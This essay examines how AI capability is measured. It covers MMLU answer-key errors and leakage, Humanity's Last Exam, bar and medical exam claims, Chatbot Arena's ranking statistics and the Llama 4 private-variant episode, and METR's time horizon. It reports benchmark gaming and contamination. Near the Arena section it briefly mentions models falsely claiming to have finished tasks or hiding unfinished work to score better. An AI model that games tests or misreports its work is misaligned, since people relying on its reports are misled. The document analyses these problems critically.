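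Removing the faulty questions changed the rankings in the worst-affected subjects. In virology, one of Meta's Llama models rose from sixteenth place to a tie for first, though only three points had originally separated the two places. The errors matter more for the total score. If about 6.5% of the questions are faulty, a model with perfect knowledge would score around 94%, so differences between models above 90% are very weak evidence of which one knows more.

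Gema and colleagues also found that, in professional law and formal logic, some models scored at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. A model that reasons correctly should disagree with a wrong answer key, so agreement suggests that it had memorised the answers. Such leakage was always likely because the questions were on the internet before MMLU existed, and developers train their models on online text.

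Deng, Zhao and colleagues looked for leakage more directly in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2023). They deleted one wrong option from each of a set of MMLU questions and asked models to supply it. GPT-4 reproduced the exact missing text 57% of the time. Some wrong options are easy to guess, such as the next number in a series, but a model that had never seen the questions would be very unlikely to do this for half of them. The experiment doesn't measure how much the leak raised GPT-4's score, since the model might have answered many of the same questions correctly anyway.

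### An exam made of questions that models failed

Dan Hendrycks, MMLU's lead author, directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. According to Wikipedia's article on Humanity's Last Exam, a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought existing benchmarks were too easy, inspired Hendrycks to create a harder one. The center and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025, and *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes how they made it. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version in 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

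The exam has 2,500 public questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees. About 41% are mathematics. Roughly a quarter are multiple choice, and the others need a short exact answer, which a second AI model checks against the official answer. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question was accepted could also be a co-author of the paper.

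A question reached human reviewers only if several leading models all failed it. For multiple-choice questions, the models together had to do worse than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Experts then narrowed these to about 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers drew the final set and a smaller private one.

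This procedure largely explains the low scores at launch. Suppose a model always answers half of the submitted questions correctly and gets each of the others right 10% of the time. It would score 55% on all of them, but only 10% once the filter removed the easy half. The real filter also rejected most attempts, since fewer than one in five stumped the models, although many attempts may have been rewordings of earlier ones. The *Nature* paper says the low scores are "partially by design". It attributes the few points that models did get to noise, because a model that failed a question during filtering can guess the answer on a later try.

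A score on this exam therefore measures progress from the weaknesses of the models available in late 2024, so an early score of 5% did not mean that models knew 5% of what experts know. The questions are also not necessarily the ones that matter most in a field, because a contributor could beat the models with an obscure detail as easily as with a deep problem. The guidelines expressly allowed questions that tested knowledge of precise historical details, trivia and local customs.

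The filter also tended to raise the share of questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answered such a question correctly was marked wrong and the question was kept. If 30 of 1,000 submissions have wrong official answers and a model solves 80% of the 970 sound questions, the filter keeps 194 sound questions and all 30 bad ones. The share of bad questions, which reviewers then have to catch, rises from 3% to about 13%.

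FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, used human experts and AI-assisted literature searches to check the exam. It concluded that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a few atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably neither a gas nor particularly inert. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that the original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

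The exam's organisers ran their own check, focused on health-related subjects, and put the error rate at 18%. The rate rose to 25% when they counted every question that even one expert objected to. Much of the disagreement was therefore over how to define an error. Chemistry and biology make up only about 18% of the exam, and FutureHouse's result can't be extended to the mathematics questions, whose answers are easier to prove. Even an error rate of 18% is high for an exam that was supposed to have unambiguous answers.

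### The name and the 74%

"Humanity's Last Exam" would probably have received less attention if it had been called "A benchmark of expert-level academic questions". Its makers meant the name fairly narrowly. Scale Labs describes the exam as "the last academic exam of its kind for AI", meaning that models that mastered it would need different kinds of tests. But the name also suggests a final contest between people and machines. Scale AI's announcement encouraged that reading a little by describing the exam as a test of whether AI had reached "world-class expert-level reasoning and knowledge capabilities" across many fields.

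Journalists played on the name. The New York Times headlined its coverage of the launch "When A.I. Passes This Test, Look Out", and The Decoder joked that humanity might flunk its own final exam. The title in *Nature* dropped the phrase and the text mostly uses the abbreviation HLE, but a University of Sydney news item (2026) from the same week used the full name. Sandle (2026) played on it in the headline *AI has passed the test but not the exam*, while warning readers not to take high scores as a sign of human-level cognition. In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind named a test of elementary tasks "Humanity's First Exam". These examples are good evidence that the name made the exam memorable. They are weaker evidence that the name made anyone rely on it, because the exam was also unusually hard at a time when models were scoring near the maximum on other benchmarks.

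The scores soon rose. In January 2025 OpenAI's o1 had the best result on the full exam, at 8%. GPT-5, released that August, scored 25.3%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The first and last of these figures aren't directly comparable. Fable 5.2 could use tools, while the standard procedure in 2025 was to ask for reasoning and then an answer. Tools can help a great deal with calculations and obscure facts, although the organisers tried to exclude questions that a quick search could answer. Developers of later models also had access to the public questions, so the *Nature* paper lists these models separately, and the organisers keep the private set to check for overfitting.

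These differences can't plausibly account for the whole rise. The organisers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis runs it without tools, gives it a weight of 10% in its overall index, and has moved the original exam to its legacy list. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond when Artificial Analysis announced the new index in October 2026. The questions are public, so leakage remains possible, and a cleaner answer key would also raise scores somewhat. Still, current models can clearly answer most questions of a kind that the models of 2024 nearly always got wrong.

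Even so, according to the *Nature* paper, a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions with verifiable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own. The exam also tested whether models' stated confidence matched their accuracy, and the early results were terrible. A well-calibrated model is right about half the time when it reports 50% confidence. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 89 percentage points for GPT-4o and still 50 for GPT-5. That gap could be more useful than the score to a doctor or lawyer deciding when to check a model's answer, but headlines rarely mentioned it.

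### Bar exams and medical licences

Some of the most persuasive exam results come from tests that people have to pass to enter a profession. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, around the top 10% of test takers. American law graduates take the bar exam to qualify as lawyers.

Eric Martínez examined the percentile in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). The figure of 90% appeared to come from the February sitting in Illinois, where many candidates have already failed in July and the average is much lower. Martínez compared the same score with other groups:

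| Comparison group | Overall percentile | Percentile on essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates, many of them repeating | about 90th | – |
| July candidates | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

GPT-4 still passed comfortably, and Martínez reproduced its score on the multiple-choice part. But "better than nine in ten test takers" and "about average among people who passed" give very different impressions of the same performance. GPT-4 did worst by comparison on the essays, the part of the exam closest to a lawyer's written work. Martínez also questioned how the essays were marked, because the graders had not followed the official procedure.

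Even a correct bar exam percentile would not show whether GPT-4 could work as a lawyer, since the exam doesn't test whether a candidate can get the facts out of a confused client or notice that a file is missing.

Medicine offers better evidence that a model's test results may not predict how well it helps people. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants could consult a chatbot, and a control group used whatever they normally would. When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

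The problems arose largely in the conversation between person and model. People left out important symptoms, and they didn't always recognise or follow the good suggestions they got. A licensing question states the relevant facts and lists a few possible answers, so it leaves out the part of the job at which these people and models failed. The models in the trial date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking questions, but an exam score can't show whether they are. The score is reasonable evidence of medical knowledge. A hospital that wants evidence of clinical competence needs a trial with patients or clinicians.

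### A review of 445 benchmarks

MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam may be much better or worse than most benchmarks, so a broader review is useful for comparison. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and an AI model screened them down to 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, they answered a standard set of questions about what it was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its makers concluded.

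About 78% of the papers defined the quality they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. At least some of the material in 38.2% of them came from human exams or other existing sources, which makes leakage more likely. In one benchmark in eight, developers chose the questions only because they were readily available, and in another 27% they did so in part.

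Convenient questions can mislead subtly. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination is a school contest that bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. Language models often struggle with large numbers, and a benchmark made from these questions would not expose this weakness.

Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates when comparing models. Just 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. These figures are poor by the standards of educational testing.

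The review counts good and bad practices but doesn't estimate how valid each benchmark is, and a badly documented test may still work. Pairs of experts who read the same paper agreed only moderately, with agreement beyond chance averaging 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also gives every benchmark equal weight, although a few famous ones get most of the attention. The research group Epoch AI has begun to inspect individual benchmarks, and the results of a recent batch were similarly discouraging. Epoch verified one benchmark, found three flawed and lacked enough information to judge four more (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

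### Exam scores and real work

The most direct way to check an exam is to see whether its scores predict performance on work people need done. Epoch AI tried this with its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as they would a colleague's. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

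Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. But on the work tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. The models tended to stick with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

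An employer choosing between those two models would have learned almost nothing useful from the index, partly because a single number can hide different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the scores of the earlier pair and puts GPT-6 Astra ahead by 166 to 164 overall but behind by 164 to 167 on software. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark results can also differ from performance at work because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for them.

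Still, this comparison covers only two models on a small number of tasks at one organisation, whose own staff did the grading. Both models are also at the very top of the range, where almost any test predicts badly. Height is a great advantage in basketball, but it predicts much less about who is best among professional players, because nearly all of them are tall. The index could fail to separate two leading models and still be excellent at distinguishing either of them from a 2023 model.

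A test of freelance work by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, the two makers of Humanity's Last Exam, fits the same pattern. AI agents attempted projects from freelance websites, such as product designs and data analyses. In October 2025 the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). The Daily Beast quoted Hendrycks as saying that AIs were smart but "not yet that useful". By mid-2026 the success rate was still below 5% (HCAMag, *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*). Projects that are nearly good enough get no credit, so the success rate can stay close to zero while models improve a lot. Epoch's partial credit shows more of that improvement.

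High scores on hard questions don't guarantee reliability on easy ones either, although we normally assume that a human expert can do simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across closely related versions of a task.

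Defenders of exam scores can reasonably reply that a model that does well on one exam usually does well on others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto compared dozens of models on a range of standard benchmarks and found that three underlying dimensions accounted for about 97% of the variation. The highest-scoring models have also produced results that they could not have copied from an answer key. Kelly and colleagues mention a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a programming contest and computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

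This shows that exam scores have tracked a real and very large improvement, so they are not meaningless. Agreement between exams is weaker evidence about what has improved, because most of them share a format. Larger models trained on more text tend to know more, reason better and have seen more of the questions, and all three would raise scores on many exams at once. Psychologists would therefore want exam scores to agree with results from quite different methods, such as supervised work. They probably would agree across several years of models, but the Epoch comparison gives good reason to doubt that they would among the leading models in any given month.

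### Who relies on the scores

Governments mostly use exam scores as background evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 countries, described how quickly AI was advancing using benchmark results, including scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The scores are suitable for that purpose because the argument needs only a broad trend. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report with many readers in government, mentioned Humanity's Last Exam in 2025 as one of the harder tests researchers had produced as AI systems neared top scores on older ones.

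In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on 19 benchmarks, including question sets such as MMLU-Pro, and reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind. The gaps were widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where models had to carry out tasks, so the exams were not the main evidence for this conclusion. The report also covered security weaknesses and censorship, which exam scores don't measure.

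The *Nature* paper on Humanity's Last Exam offers the exam as a common reference point for policymakers in discussions of risk and "necessary governance measures". The EU's AI Act already includes benchmark results among several criteria for deciding which models pose systemic risk, but it names no exam and sets no pass mark. If lawmakers had set a pass mark for Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025, when the best score was 8%, they would have done so without knowing how many of the official answers were wrong.

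## Chatbot Arena: ranking models by popular vote

Visitors to the Chatbot Arena website ask whatever they like and vote for the better of two answers. Because it has no fixed questions or answer key, it largely avoids the problem of developers training models on leaked exam questions. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023, and it was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. In April 2025, the software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores.

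### How votes become a ranking

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of Arena voters, describes how voting works. A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two models chosen by the site, shown side by side and labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation, then picks a winner, declares a tie or rejects both answers. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a famous name can't sway it.

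Counting each model's wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents. Arena first used Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess, and then changed to the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. Each model *i* has a strength π*ᵢ*, and the probability that it beats model *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*).

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose model A wins two votes out of three against B, and B wins two out of three against C. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly and imply that A would beat C in 4/5 of votes, even if voters never compare the two. This lets the site rank hundreds of models when most pairs have few or no direct contests.

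The published score is a logarithm of the model's strength, scaled so that a lead of *d* points means an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A 30-point lead gives a win rate of about 54%, and a 100-point lead gives about 64%. A lead that looks large on the leaderboard can therefore mean that voters only slightly prefer one model.

Only the differences between scores have any meaning. Arena could add 500 points to every model and the predictions would stay the same.

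### What voters reward

Arena calls its leaderboard "The Official AI Ranking" and invites visitors to vote for "the world's best AI models". The leaderboard is therefore meant to measure something like overall quality, but the site records which of two answers a volunteer preferred.

Users' votes are the right thing to record for some purposes. A company that wants people to enjoy talking to its chatbot has good reason to care about them, and the site's founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), reported that they agreed well with the judgments of expert raters. But voters can't always tell whether an answer is correct, especially if they asked because they didn't know. The voters and their questions are also unusual. Many visitors are software developers, and a sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer. Prompts can't exceed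 12,000 characters, which rules out many long documents. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper about AI, concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find the answers, and provide little information about performance on long tasks with serious consequences.

Voters also like long, neatly formatted answers. In August 2024 the site's operators added the length of each answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages to the Bradley–Terry calculation. The calculation estimates how much each of these features helps an answer win and removes that advantage from the scores. Length had by far the largest effect. After this adjustment, which the site calls style control, small models such as GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

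Style control corrects for one kind of construct-irrelevant variance, but it can also remove real differences in quality. A longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more useful information, and the adjustment can remove some of that advantage. It also can't correct for features that nobody has measured, such as flattery.

### Llama 4 and the best of 27

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 and advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it in second place. In the announcement, Meta described the version with that score as an experimental chat version. That version gave long, chatty answers full of emojis and was not available to download. When Arena tested the public version, it came 32nd. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the first version was customised for human preference. Arena also tightened its rules. Critics also accused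 Meta of training on benchmark questions, which the company denied.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested many more versions than the public knew about. They combined data from several sources, covering 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they repeatedly collected contests from the site and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google. Models sometimes misidentify themselves, so the counts are approximate. Arena published scores only for models that providers released, so a provider could test many variants and show the public only the best one.

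This would inflate scores even if all the variants were equally good. Suppose 27 variants each have a true score of 1,400, and each measurement has a standard error of 10 points. On average, the highest of the 27 measured scores will be about two standard errors too high, so the provider can expect to publish a score of about 1,420 for a 1,400-point model. A 20-point lead means winning only 53% of votes, but in March 2026 just 22 points separated the best models of the top four companies. An error of that size could also decide who gets paid in a prediction market that settles on the Arena ranking.

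A standard error of 10 points is realistic. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model from Cohere, the AI company where many of them worked, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the standard error was roughly 10. Four other models ranked between the two copies. The researchers also submitted two different candidates for the final version of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

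Some of that second gap could reflect a real difference in what voters liked. A provider that privately tests 27 variants benefits from luck and also learns which style wins votes.

Arena replied that finding the best variant is a good thing. It calculated that luck adds only about 11 points to the score after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this bias soon shrinks towards zero as new people vote on the released model. It also objected, fairly, that the 100-point gain in the paper's simulation depended on how much variation the researchers chose to put in. The paper's summary of the simulation is also confusing, because one passage reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and another reports about 50 points from 20.

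The 11-point and 20-point estimates are easier to reconcile. For closely matched models, the standard error after *n* votes is roughly 347/√*n* points, ignoring ties, which is 10 points after about 1,200 votes and 6 points after 3,000. If each of 50 variants received 3,000 votes, the luckiest would score about 14 points too high, which is close to Arena's figure. New votes dilute the error, but a model with 3,000 votes from testing needs another 3,000 to halve it, and by then the launch is over and newspapers have reported the ranking.

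Arena also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. This is true, but a provider that publishes only the best of several results exploits that noise.

### Unequal exposure and retired models

Singh and colleagues also found that some companies' models appeared far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka. Appearing in more contests makes a model's Bradley–Terry score more precise but doesn't by itself raise it. Providers benefit mainly from the information, because they see another real prompt with every contest. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data.

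Prompts from one month help a developer prepare for the next. Cohere found that 7.3% of the prompts it received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To test how much such data could help, the researchers trained three versions of a small model and compared them with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 prompts from Arena. The version with no Arena data in its final stage of training won 23.5% of comparisons, and the version with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Adding Arena data did not improve scores on MMLU, the written exam.

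That is a relative gain of 112%. Arena rejected the figure because another AI model, rather than human voters, had judged the answers. Rankings on this set of prompts normally agree very closely with Arena's, but they may not for a model trained on similar prompts. The experiment is good evidence that developers can train for this kind of test without improving a model's general knowledge, but it doesn't show how many points the training would add on the live site.

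Another disagreement was mostly about definitions. Arena complained that the paper put open models' share of the data at 8.8%, when the official figure was 40.9%. The smaller figure covers only fully open-source models, which come with their code and training data. The published version of the paper gives 8.9% for these and another 29.7% for open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose makers disclose less. Together these make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

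The paper's last major complaint was that models disappeared from Arena's contests. Arena listed 47 as retired, but the researchers found that 205 of the 243 had almost stopped appearing. This affected 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of models in each of the two open groups, so the groups differed less than one might expect from the total.

Retiring models can distort the ranking because the prompts change over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. A retired model that was good at Russian would keep a score based mainly on English conversations, and that score would also affect the estimates for its former opponents. In a simulation with four invented models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order of the others. The simulation shows that the problem is possible, but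 not how much it has affected the real leaderboard.

The researchers asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a provider could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena accepted neither proposal. It promised to mark retired models clearly and to state that any provider may test several variants, if capacity allows. It denied favouring large companies and said that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models that year. If a provider tests more than 10 variants at once, Arena would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model has 2,000 new votes. A provider that tests exactly 10 would not get the label, although in the earlier example the best of 10 equally good variants would still score about 15 points too high.

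### The gap between American and Chinese models

Arena scores reached policymakers mainly through the AI Index, the annual report of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* expressed differences in Arena scores as percentages, and a brief for policymakers, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights*, used them as evidence that the leading models were converging. The *AI Index Report 2026* listed the best American model at 1,503 and the best Chinese model at 1,464, called this a 2.7% lead, and concluded that the performance gap had "effectively closed".

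The percentage is 39 points divided by 1,464, and it has no useful meaning because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every score would reduce the American lead to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4%, but voters would still prefer the American model 56% of the time.

The table converts the gaps in the two editions into expected win rates. The January 2024 figure comes from Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*, which charts data from the 2025 edition. The Decoder reproduced that edition's February 2025 scores.

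| Month | Edition | Best US score | Best Chinese score | Gap | US win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2025 | – | – | 103 | 64% |
| February 2025 | 2025 | 1,385 | 1,362 | 23 | 53% |
| February 2025 | 2026 | 1,405 | 1,400 | 5 | 51% |
| March 2026 | 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 | 56% |

The two editions report different gaps for the same month. The 2026 edition used scores with style control, which probably explains much of the difference, though Arena also revises old scores as votes accumulate. An analyst can apparently shrink the gap from 23 points to 5 by changing how the scores account for long answers and bullet points. In the 2026 edition's figures, the American lead grew from 5 points to 39 in the thirteen months before the report announced that the gap had closed. The edition does say that the gap fluctuated over the year, and it warns, citing Singh and colleagues, that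 high Arena scores may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

The figure became less accurate as others repeated it. The Next Web (2026) reported that the gap, which was between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in 2023, had "collapsed to 2.7%". The earlier numbers came from written benchmarks such as MMLU, where a percentage point is one question in a hundred, so the comparison mixes two unrelated scales. On those same benchmarks, the gaps at the end of 2024 were between 0.3 and 8.1 percentage points. A United Nations University page wrongly put six companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, within 25 points of each other. Only the four American companies were that close, while Alibaba trailed the leader by 54 points and DeepSeek by 79.

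Axios' *U.S.'s AI lead over China rapidly shrinking* (2025) presented the previous year's results to readers in Washington and noted that many leaders there consider the competition critical to national security. Some other measures available to them give a different impression. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee on competition with China that the best Chinese models were "several months or more" behind. He included a chart from the 2026 AI Index but did not repeat the 2.7% figure, and he illustrated his comparison of models with data from Artificial Analysis. The US government's 2025 tests had also found DeepSeek's models behind.

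Arena's own scores are consistent with a lag of several months. The best American score rose by 98 points between February 2025 and March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, a 39-point gap equals a delay of about five months. The conversion is rough, but it is much more useful than "2.7%" to an official considering export controls.

Votes may also understate the gap between models on difficult work. If both models answer an easy question perfectly, the vote depends on taste or luck, so the scores get closer as people ask more such questions. Two models could have a 56% win rate between them and still differ much more in how often they can complete a long programming task.

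### From university project to company

Arena was never entirely independent of the industry. The 2024 paper named sponsors including Google, Microsoft and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Arena became a business in 2025, with a $100 million seed round in May, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), an announcement by the company's law firm, put Arena's value at $1.7 billion in January 2026. One of the two lead investors was the University of California's own investment arm. By October the valuation had reached $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

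Arena's revenue comes from a service introduced in September 2025, which sells detailed analysis of users' votes to AI developers and other businesses. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026. Arena therefore earns money from companies whose products it ranks. Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest when they charge the companies whose debt they rate.

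One risk is that paying customers learn more about what voters like. Singh and colleagues objected to large developers getting more of this information through private tests, and Arena now has a commercial reason to supply it. It also has less reason to adopt rules its biggest customers dislike, such as publishing every private score. None of this shows that customers can buy higher scores, and Arena would lose much of its value if people thought they could.

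Arena has also begun to rank models on safety. When it announced the October funding, it said that the world needed a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe and behaves as people expect, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Its new alignment ranking is based on whether models take actions that nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary list, and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. If the ranking relies on users to notice these faults, a model could score better by hiding unfinished work more effectively.

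## METR's time horizon: task length as a measure of progress

An exam score of 90% or an Arena score of 1,503 gives a non-specialist very little idea of what a model can do. METR tried to solve this problem by measuring models in hours of human work. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed in about half of its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

METR designed the measure carefully, publishes its data and error ranges, and has publicly corrected its own mistakes. The main doubts are about how far the result applies beyond software tasks, because people now use the graph to argue about AI in general.

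### Tasks, timings and a curve

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the original study, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. The longest tasks take about 30 hours. Software marks every answer.

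Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, then did most of the tasks while being timed. According to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the study, METR paid them extra for speed or success. An attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or reached the eight-hour limit. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than the ordinary mean. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no timings.

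Each model attempts each task several times, usually six to eight. METR then fits a curve in which success falls with the logarithm of task length:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls each time the task's length doubles.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the log-odds of success are −1.2 and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, and 1.39 / 0.6 is about 2.3, so the task has to be 2.3 doublings shorter than an hour, which makes the model's 80% horizon about 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar drop in real models, whose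 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

"Half the time" is an average across tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again on a task it has just failed will therefore often not help.

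### From two seconds to a working week

The original study covered models from 2019 to 2025. GPT-2, the oldest, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 had one of about 110 minutes. Over that period the horizon doubled every 207 days, or roughly seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks, which it described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table shows how the change affected some estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

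| Model | 50% horizon, 170 tasks | 50% horizon, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) |
| o3 | 1.6 hours (0.8–2.8) | 2.0 hours (1.2–3.4) |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours (1.8–21) | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | about 12 hours (5.3–66) |

The new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones, so the trend became steeper. Since 2023 the horizon had doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one. The difference is within the margin of error, but it shows that the measured speed of progress depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

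*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figure for Opus 4.6. METR first estimated the model's time horizon at 14.5 hours, with an upper limit of 98 hours. In March 2026, METR found a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The four other estimates in the last column predate the correction.

In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That November it published a revised suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an account in The Information, reported that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the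 horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

In press coverage of the update, both Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) described the original graph as showing a doubling about every four months. The original figure was seven months, while four months is roughly the pace since 2023.

### When the tasks run out

To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. A model with a 12-hour horizon passes most of the 228-task suite, so the estimate of its horizon depends on a handful of long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. Written exams have a similar problem when the leading models all score above 90%.

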